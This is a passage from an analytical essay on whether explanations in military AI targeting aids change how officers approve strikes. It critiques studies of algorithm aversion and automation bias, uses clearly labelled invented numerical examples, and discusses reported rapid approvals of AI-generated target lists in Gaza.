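The abstract also describes the explanation only briefly, as "explainable AI" features. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, calls it more detailed information. An anonymous commenter on Schneier's post wrote that the scenarios in the second experiment came with three points of source data. If that is right, participants saw some of the evidence for each strike, much as naval officers did in the TADMUS window that listed the basis for an assessment. They may not have seen how the software weighed this evidence or how confident it was.

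### What the researchers found

The abstract and Shereshevsky's essay agree on the main results but differ in some details:

| | Abstract | Shereshevsky's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Machine or human source | Strong evidence of algorithm aversion | Participants were more willing to approve strikes based on human intelligence |
| High collateral damage | Aversion was especially strong | The gap was especially large |
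| With explanations | Aversion was lower | The gap disappeared |
| Automation bias | Results ran contrary to widespread fears | No evidence of it |
| Quality of evaluation | Explanations made it more thoughtful | Not mentioned |

Neither account gives approval rates or ratings of certainty for any condition, so the size of the gap is unclear. It need not have been large to be statistically significant. Suppose each experiment had 1,000 participants, half of them received machine intelligence and half human intelligence, and each person made one decision. If about half of them approved the strike, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be

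√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.032

A gap of just over 6 percentage points would then be significant. If each person judged several strikes, an even smaller gap could be.

The same arithmetic applies to the claim that the gap disappeared. In these invented experiments, a gap of 8 points without explanations would be significant and a gap of 4 points with them would not. But the 4-point drop has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. To show that explanations reduced the gap, the researchers would have to test that drop directly. It is unclear from the abstract whether they did.

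### Whether explanations caused the change

It also matters whether the researchers randomly assigned participants to see an explanation, which neither the abstract nor the essay states. According to the reader's comment, both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and the second added the explanatory data. If so, whether participants saw an explanation may have depended only on which experiment they were in.

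The comparison of machine and human sources would still be sound within each experiment if the researchers assigned the sources at random. But other differences between the experiments could have changed the gap. For example, the second group might have had more technical training, or the scenarios might have been easier to judge. Pharmer and colleagues' comparison with an earlier study had the same weakness.

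The gap could also have shrunk because approval rates were very high or very low overall. If 97 per cent of participants approved a well-supported strike recommended by a human source, the approval rate for a machine's recommendation could hardly be much lower. Randomly assigning explanations within one experiment would remove the differences between samples but would not prevent this ceiling effect, which can be detected only from the approval rates.

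Those rates would also show which group changed. Suppose that, without explanations, participants approved 60 per cent of strikes from human analysts and 50 per cent of those from the machine. If both groups then saw more detail, the gap could have closed in several ways:

| | Human analyst | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60% | 50% |
| More approvals for the machine | 60% | 60% |
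| Fewer approvals for the human analyst | 50% | 50% |
| Some of each | 55% | 55% |

If approvals fell only for strikes recommended by human analysts, the details would have made participants more critical of those analysts without changing how they treated the machine. But a commander who read only that explanations had reduced aversion would probably assume that officers had become more willing to approve the machine's strikes.

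### Why the gap could close without more trust

People can treat two sources alike even if they continue to trust one of them less. Suppose an officer believes that a human analyst identifies the right target 80 per cent of the time and the machine 70 per cent. The officer then sees three independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely to appear if the target is genuine as if it is not. Together they multiply the odds that the target is genuine by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27:

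Human analyst: odds of 4 to 1 become 108 to 1, or 99 per cent

Machine: odds of 7 to 3 become 63 to 1, or 98 per cent

The officer's opinion of the machine has not changed, but the gap in the officer's belief falls from ten percentage points to less than one because the evidence outweighs the source.

A crude model of the decision can also explain why the gap was larger when more civilians were at risk. Let p be the probability that the target is genuine, B the value of hitting a genuine target and C the expected harm to civilians. If the officer could measure B and C on the same scale, which real officers cannot, the officer might approve a strike only when

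p × B > C

If the harm equals half the target's value, p must exceed 50 per cent, and if it equals three quarters of the value, p must exceed 75 per cent.

| | Human analyst | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Low harm, no details (needs 50%) | 80%: approve | 70%: approve |
| High harm, no details (needs 75%) | 80%: approve | 70%: reject |
| High harm, with details (needs 75%) | 99%: approve | 98%: approve |

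This officer produces the whole reported pattern, in which the source matters only when harm is high and stops mattering when the officer sees more evidence. Yet the officer does not become more suspicious of machines as the stakes rise or trust them more after an explanation.

Rejecting the machine's strike in the middle row may not be a bias either. It would be reasonable if the software was less reliable than the analysts, or if the officer did not know how reliable it was and so was cautious. In their project description, Shereshevsky and colleagues say people might also prefer human intelligence because they are unsure who would be accountable for a machine's mistake. To call the lower approval rate a mistake, the researchers would need to show that the two sources were equally reliable and that participants knew it.

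The calculation also assumes that the three pieces of evidence are independent. If all of them came from one mobile phone that had changed hands, they would count as only one, and the officer's 98 per cent would be far too high. An explanation that listed them separately would then make a wrong strike look well supported.

### Approval and accuracy

A participant who approves more of the strikes a machine recommends may be accepting more good recommendations, more bad ones or both. In another invented example, the machine recommends 100 strikes, of which 70 are sound and 30 are not, because the target is a civilian or the harm would be excessive. Officers approve 50 without explanations and 60 with them, and 60 is also how many they would approve if a human analyst had made the recommendations.

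| | Without explanations | Helpful explanations | Merely persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes approved | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Sound strikes approved (hits) | 40 of 70 | 54 of 70 | 42 of 70 |
| Unsound strikes approved (misuse) | 10 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Right decisions | 60 | 78 | 54 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.61 | 1.59 | 0.00 |

The gap between the machine and the human analyst closes in both columns with explanations. Officers approve fewer unsound strikes with the helpful explanations, but with the persuasive ones they approve eight more and can no longer tell sound strikes from unsound ones. A researcher who recorded only approvals could not distinguish the two cases.

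If Israeli officers responded like the Australian participants in Tatasciore and colleagues' pooled analysis, explanations would lead them to approve more recommended strikes, and they would still miss about as many wrong ones as before.

More explainable recommendations can also improve accuracy without winning users' full acceptance. In a study of people working with AI agents, published by National Intelligence University (2023), experienced professionals were more accurate when the agent's recommendations were more explainable. Yet people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Those who did not consider themselves experts were more likely to accept the agent's recommendations when it presented them differently each time.

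The finding of no automation bias is similarly limited, because comparing the two sources shows only whether people defer to a machine more than to a human analyst. They could still defer too much to both. If participants approved 95 per cent of the unsound strikes that human analysts proposed and 90 per cent of those that the machine proposed, the comparison would suggest aversion to the machine, even though participants had accepted most of its mistakes.

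Automation bias may also take time to develop. Gegoff and colleagues' participants may have become complacent over 120 missions with a reliable aid, but someone who uses a targeting aid only for the length of a survey has little chance to do so. The Israeli results therefore do not rule out the quick approvals that the press described, which reportedly came after operators had grown used to the system.

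The experiment is still good evidence against the simpler claim that people with military training defer to a targeting recommendation just because it comes from a machine. Shereshevsky argues that many legal and ethical scholars assume such deference without evidence. He also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

To measure accuracy, researchers could include scenarios with a factual error, such as a report that places the target in a building he left the day before. They would then compare how explanations changed approvals of sound and unsound strikes:

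benefit = (H₁ − H₀) − (F₁ − F₀)

H is the share of sound strikes approved and F is the share of unsound strikes approved, with explanations (1) or without them (0). In the invented example, the helpful explanations score 0.33 and the persuasive ones −0.24. Whether the civilian harm is excessive is less clear-cut, but a panel of experienced military lawyers could mark the scenarios on which they all agreed.

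### The claim of more thoughtful evaluation

The researchers conclude that explanations led participants to evaluate the machine's recommendations more thoughtfully. They do not say in the abstract how they measured this, so the claim could mean that participants took longer, gave better reasons, felt more certain or paid more attention to the facts of each case.

The reader who commented on Schneier's post wrote that the Israeli researchers also measured how certain participants were, and that technological literacy predicted certainty. People who understand technology may have had better reasons to be sure of their decisions, or may just have felt more comfortable with the screen. Certainty would be poor evidence of accurate decisions, since See and colleagues' cue boxes raised it without improving accuracy.

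The gap's disappearance is slightly better evidence, because participants who judged a strike on its facts would have less reason to care who supplied those facts. But the gap would also disappear if participants found a list of three facts so convincing that they stopped looking for problems.

A choice experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers vary several features of a scenario independently and estimate how much each one affects the decision. For a strike, a simple version would be

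ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × M + c × D + e × S

where P is the probability of approval, M is 1 for a machine source and 0 for a human one, D is the expected civilian harm and S is the strength of the evidence. Algorithm aversion would make b negative. If explanations made people more thoughtful, b should move towards zero, while e should grow because strong and weak evidence would lead to more different decisions. If explanations only made people readier to approve, the main change would be a rise in a.

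The Australian Army Research Centre describes a study of AI-supported battlefield decisions that used choice modelling of this kind, followed by an open-ended questionnaire. In related work, researchers monitored participants as they made choices about lethal force in realistic simulations. The Centre reports that people may not always consider an AI system's information. This would differ from both automation bias and algorithm aversion, and an experiment that compared only two sources could miss it, because participants who ignored the intelligence from both would approve strikes equally often for each.

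### Who took part, and how quickly

The abstract describes the participants only as Israeli military personnel, without giving their roles or distinguishing serving soldiers from reservists. An intelligence officer who reviews targets every week may read three pieces of source data very differently from a driver or a medic. Results for the whole sample could hide this difference unless the researchers analysed the roles separately.

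According to the reader's comment, approvals were also more common among participants who wanted revenge against the adversary, men, and people with conservative political views. If the comment is accurate, approval partly reflected attitudes to the enemy and to the use of force. Explaining the evidence for a target would not necessarily change those attitudes, and two participants could find the evidence equally convincing but decide differently.

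Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay mentions a time limit. If there was none, participants could have read the extra details at their own pace, and the experiments would show little about explanations under time pressure. Shereshevsky expects that pressure to grow. He contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 in a day. An officer who reviewed all 50 in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each, including time to weigh the harm to civilians.

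At that rate, even strong aversion would not keep the number of strikes low. Officers who approved 60 per cent of the 100 human-generated targets in a year would approve 60 strikes, but more than 9,000 if they approved only 50 per cent of the machine's targets.

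## How closely the simulated tasks resemble operations

The Israeli participants judged proposed strikes, which is close to the real decision, but in a survey where nobody would be hit. Students using the Australian Recommender worked under time pressure, but they chose between search vehicles. These differences from real operations matter if they change the effect of an explanation. Four other studies provide some evidence on whether they do.

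*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave military cadets and civilians the same identification task. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) compared experienced controllers with students. The other two studies were meant to be realistic. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues), cadets decided whether to shoot people shown in filmed scenes. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), military pilots flew an F-16 simulator.

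The table compares these four with the main experiments described earlier. A dash means that a figure is unavailable or does not apply.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Time allowed | Reliability of the aid | Cases with a real target | Aid | Right answer known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TADMUS evaluation, 1996 | 8 expert naval teams | Spot and handle air threats | Pace of the scenario | — | — | Working prototype | Judged by five experts |
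| Bunting and colleagues | Military pilots | Air combat | Pace of the opponent | No advice | All | Calculated missile zones | Outcome of the fight |
| See and colleagues | 12 air base volunteers | Find a launcher in a radar image | No limit | Launcher boxed in two thirds of images | All | Working detector | Yes |
| Chan | 27 defence staff | Identify ships | No limit | 70% | — | Scripted | Yes |
| Daronnat and colleagues | 180 people online | Shoot down missiles | A few seconds each | 80% | 70% | Simulated | Yes |
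| Gardony, Whitig and Okano | 29 soldiers | Shoot or spare a figure | Until the figure arrives | Improves as the figure nears | Half | Simulated | Yes |
| Nitzl and colleagues | 29 soldiers | Brief a commander | 30 minutes | — | — | Working tools | Set by seven analysts |
| Vogl and colleagues | 24 Army aviators | Four cockpit tasks at once | Continuous | — | — | Working software | Task scores only |
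| Australian Recommender experiments | Mostly students | Choose a search vehicle | 12 to 60 seconds | 65 to 90% | — | Scripted | Yes |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve strikes | None mentioned | — | — | Replica | No |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Tell friendly from enemy aircraft | 7 or 10 seconds | About 50% | — | Scripted | Yes |
| Cartocci and colleagues | 11 experts, 10 students | Resolve aircraft conflicts | — | — | All | Working algorithm | Not scored |
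| Dobos and colleagues | 81 cadets | Shoot or hold fire | About 20 seconds | Labels right, wrong or absent | Weapon in half the clips | Scripted | Set by rules of engagement |
| Scielzo and Lin | 14 military pilots, 14 novices | Attack air defences | 15 minutes per mission | 0 to 100%, by mission | Targets and decoys | Scripted | Yes |

No experiment in the table combines experienced operators, working software, a tight time limit and known answers. The experiments that measured acceptance of right and wrong advice most precisely mostly used scripted aids. Experiments with working software seldom recorded whether the advice was right.

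### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues surveyed cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with respondents to a 2022 public survey in nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the wings and tail, then classified ten aircraft under time limits. For most of the aircraft, they received advice from a supposed algorithm or human analyst and could then change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time.

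Cadets followed wrong machine advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. The trial counts suggest these are shares of all easier trials with machine advice, including those where the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

Because of this gap, an explanation that halved misuse in both groups would prevent about nine errors per hundred wrong recommendations among civilians but about four among cadets. An experiment on civilians would therefore overstate the benefit for cadets by about a factor of two.

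Testing only civilians can also hide an effect that appears in cadets. Cadets given advice switched their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that its source had "undergone extensive testing and training", and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. For civilians the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. (A table in the same paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high, with no explanation of the difference.)

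Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of better calibration. The response was sensible given what the cadets had been told, but the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so advice from the "extensively tested" source was no more accurate. A false reassurance would probably have misled the cadets more than the civilians.

It is unclear why the groups differed. Kahn and colleagues credit military education and exposure to AI, though they say they cannot prove it. Cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft in practice rounds without time pressure. Civilians identified 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have little reason to resist advice. The statistical model still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but the groups also differed in nationality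 and in the year they were surveyed.

The paper reports that both groups rejected correct machine advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is a poor measure of disuse because the researchers counted advice as followed only when a participant switched to it. The trial counts suggest that the rejections include participants who had the right answer from the start and kept it.

The cadets are students with an average age under 23. They represent junior officers better than the public does, but the survey cannot show how an officer with fifteen years of service would respond.

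### Experienced controllers and trainees

At a French training school, Cartocci and colleagues tested an explanation aid for air traffic control software on both experts and students. The software searches for ways to keep aircraft apart. One display showed only the proposed routes and the instructions to give each pilot. The other added a heat map of the alternatives the software had tried, with green areas where aircraft would stay more than 7 nautical miles apart and red areas where they would not. The 11 experts had an average of 15 years of operational experience, and the 10 students were close to finishing their training.

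The researchers estimated workload from electrical activity in the brain. They divided the strength of a slow rhythm at the front of the head, which increases with mental effort, by that of a faster rhythm at the back, which decreases with effort. Workload was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034), but the effect was small, accounting for under 2 per cent of the variation, and was based on one scored scenario per display. The drop was about the same for experts and students, though with so few people in each group, the test could have missed a sizeable difference between them.

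Students were more willing than experts to use the software with either display. In interviews, experts preferred the plain display. They worried that the heat map would clutter the screen and slow them down, and said the software did not capture how they balanced delays across several flights. Participants thought fuller explanations were more useful for training and planning than for live control. A study of students alone would have found a similar drop in workload but would have overestimated acceptance.

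Cartocci and colleagues report no accuracy or decision times. Lower workload could mean that controllers understood the proposal more easily, or that they checked it less.

### Shooting instead of answering a survey

People's actions when a scene is moving may differ from what they say they would approve. For the Australian Army, Dobos and colleagues filmed actors in two settings and had officer cadets watch the clips in the role of gunners covering a patrol. The cadets aimed a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot, under orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels imitating object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

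The labels made no significant difference to whether cadets chose correctly. What the person carried made a large difference in the first setting, where someone came out of a cabin with either a rifle or a camera. For the sharper version of the footage, the published estimates give

ln(P / (1 − P)) = 0.84 − 1.72 × D

where P is the probability of a correct decision, averaged over clothing and labels, and D is −1 for a rifle and 1 for a camera. If this is an ordinary logistic model, cadets were right about 93 per cent of the time when the person had a rifle and 29 per cent when the person had a camera. In other words, they shot most of the people with cameras. There was plenty of room for a correct label to help.

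In the second setting, the same calculation gives about 95 per cent correct decisions, whether the person held a gun or a phone. That left little room for labels to improve accuracy, so their lack of effect there is much less informative.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that cadets relied on what they saw themselves, partly because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong. The result does not rule out that labels matter in some cases. The standard errors for the label effects ranged from 0.21 to 0.43, and at the upper end even a doubling of the odds of a correct decision would not have been significant. The labels also came with no confidence value or reason, so a cadet who doubted a label had no further information from it to consider.

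If operators ignore a cue, explaining it may have no effect, or it may lead them to consider the cue. Only an experiment with both plain and explained labels could show which happens. Recording clicks also makes the task only partly resemble combat, since the person on the screen cannot shoot back and a cadet who kills a photographer in the simulation faces no inquiry.

### A more realistic cockpit

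Scielzo and Lin built a mission around collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside a crewed fighter. Each participant sat in the cockpit of an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to direct four of the uncrewed jets against enemy air defences. The tablet gave each suspected radar site a confidence score from 0 to 100, and participants were to treat a score above 80 as a recommendation to attack. The experimenters made some scores misleading, so that decoys looked like targets or targets like decoys. In half the missions, some fishing boats turned hostile and the participant had to steer around them.

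Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout each mission. The average was 3.82 in missions with all or mostly correct recommendations and 2.37 in the others. Trust also seemed to depend on whether the first few recommendations were right and to change little when accuracy changed later in the mission. This last finding is less certain because the paper's text and design table give different sequences of right and wrong recommendations for two of the four missions.

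An operator whose trust settles early would especially need an explanation that shows when the aid's performance has changed. The tablet offered something like this by letting participants open the individual aircraft's sensor readings to check a score. But this option was available in every mission, and Scielzo and Lin do not report how often participants used it or whether those who did made better decisions.

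The researchers concede that, despite the greater realism, the boats may not have been demanding enough to raise workload as intended. The simulator's metal shell also interfered with the wrist sensors, so the researchers lost much of their physiological data. Some features were less realistic than the cockpit. A light on the tablet blinked if participants had not rated their trust for 45 seconds, which may have reminded them to question the aid, and participants received a report after each decision on whether they had been right.

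Half the participants had never flown a fighter, so the study could have shown whether experience changes how people use advice, but Scielzo and Lin give no separate accuracy or compliance figures for the two groups. The pilots scored higher on a questionnaire about trusting technology (3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.58), but they were also 17 years older on average. Scielzo and Lin's employer, the simulation company CAE USA, funded the work.

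### Rare errors and rare targets

Many laboratory aids are wrong in a quarter of cases, which gives participants regular practice at catching errors. A fielded aid that was wrong once in a hundred cases would give its users almost no such practice. They would probably accept most of its advice without an explanation, so an explanation could add few hits. In Gegoff and colleagues' reliability study, most of the gain in hits came with the less reliable aid. The gains measured in laboratories may therefore shrink with better aids. Explanations have mostly failed to expose the aid's errors, which would be rarer and more surprising with a better aid.

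The share of real targets also affects how many of the software's flags are right. Suppose software flags 90 per cent of enemies and 10 per cent of civilians. If half the people in view are enemies, as in the headset experiment, 90 per cent of the flags are right. If only 2 per cent are enemies, 16 per cent of the flags are right, by Bayes' rule.

If an explanation made operators more willing to accept a flag, it would improve their decisions in the first case and cause many wrongful shots in the second, even with the same software. The task in See and colleagues' experiment was even less realistic in this respect, because every image contained a launcher and participants never had to decide that there was nothing to find.

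### Scripted aids and immediate feedback

With a scripted aid, researchers decide which errors it makes and whether its explanation can reveal them. The Recommender's omissions were visible in its graph, while the reasons Chan's agent gave looked sound even when the agent was wrong. Both results depend on those choices, and neither shows how often a real system makes either kind of error. Working software is less convenient to study, but it makes the errors that users will encounter.

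Students using the Recommender also got feedback after every mission, whereas an assessment of a real strike may come days later or never establish who was in the building. Operators would then have to take the explanation's reliability largely on trust, and a display that students learned to use well in an hour could keep misleading operators for months.

### Twenty seconds for a target

The best-known figure for the pace of real approvals comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine. One source, quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), reported spending about 20 seconds on each target marked by the Israeli system Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was male. According to the same account, officers had approval early in the war in Gaza to adopt the system's lists without having to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had selected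 those targets.

The Israeli military disputes this. It said that "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law (The Conversation, *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*). It also said that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives and that its information systems are "merely tools for analysts" (The Washington Times, 2024).

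Outside commentators disagree as well. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes the reported haste to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the Washington Post, think the early accounts of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong. They think the strikes reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

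The reported 20 seconds, if accurate, falls between the 12- and 25-second limits that Tatasciore and Loft used, but the tasks are very different. Students with the 12-second limit could see all the evidence for one recommendation on one screen and had been told to judge it. The reviewer reportedly had slightly longer but was checking one fact about the target, with no duty to look at the rest of the evidence. Officers in that setting might not read even a well-designed explanation, and a rule requiring them to examine the evidence would matter more than the format of the display.

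If the military's account is right, analysts examine each target before anyone approves it, and an explanation would help them most during that examination. Laboratory time limits of under a minute would then be too short to resemble operations, and the 30 minutes in the German intelligence experiment might be closer.

### What field trials disclose

Exercises with serving personnel could settle some of these questions, but public accounts of them contain few results. *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation* (Henley, 2025), written for the US Air Force's public affairs office, describes Experiment 3, a targeting exercise the service ran at its battle laboratory in Nevada in June 2025. An application built under the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting software, recommended courses of action to teams dealing with targets that appeared at short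 notice. Observers compared its recommendations with what the operators chose without relying on it.

That comparison could have shown how often the software was right and whether it made the same mistakes as people. The lead planner said the exercise focused on the accuracy of the recommendations, but the article gives no accuracy figures, decision times or participant count. It does not mention whether operators could see reasons for a recommendation. A full report was to go to Air Force leaders.

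The service disclosed more about DASH 2, a trial the following month in which seven developer teams built tools to match weapons to targets. The US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. For one tool, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 per cent. Laboratory aids that are right 65 to 90 per cent of the time may therefore be reasonable models of an early military prototype.

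A general involved in the trial was more guarded in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software took about eight seconds to generate ten options and operators took 16 minutes to generate three, but that the software's options were not always workable. One kind of mistake he described was choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. This is very like the Recommender's missing storm, and displaying the factors in the calculation might expose it in the same way.

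The two accounts are hard to reconcile on quantity. According to the official release, there were 30 times as many options as human teams produced, while the general's figures work out to about three times as many. The eight seconds covers only producing the options, which someone still has to check. According to the release, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent five seconds on each would need 25 minutes for one problem, longer than the 16 minutes operators took to devise options themselves.

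Air Force researchers collected workload data during DASH 2, but the release does not include those data or how often operators accepted unworkable options. Even those figures could not have isolated the effect of explanations, because developers kept changing their tools over the two weeks and no published comparison varied the tools' explanations.

### The case for simple tasks

A simple task lets researchers observe far more decisions. Gegoff and colleagues' 193 participants each completed 120 missions, which produced more than 23,000 decisions with known answers. The F-16 study had 28 participants who each saw at most 20 recommendations, for a maximum of 560. If an aid is wrong in 1% of cases, a participant would have to judge 1,000 recommendations to encounter ten errors. At 25 seconds each, that would take about seven hours without breaks. This is feasible with a few paid students but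 very difficult to arrange with fighter pilots.

Simple tasks also let researchers change one thing at a time. In the Australian experiments, they could present the same mission with or without the hazard symbols. Any difference in results therefore had few possible causes, unlike differences in the more realistic TADMUS evaluation.

Gegoff and colleagues' participants had ample time and a graph of the aid's calculations, yet still missed much of its wrong advice. Their failure on such an easy task is informative because there is no obvious reason to expect better performance under harder conditions. Trained operators might still do better, as the West Point cadets did.

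Researchers can also study the same effect with both kinds of task, as Waldron and colleagues did with pilots' memory for fused displays. Researchers studying explanation aids have rarely tested a result from one kind of task in the other.
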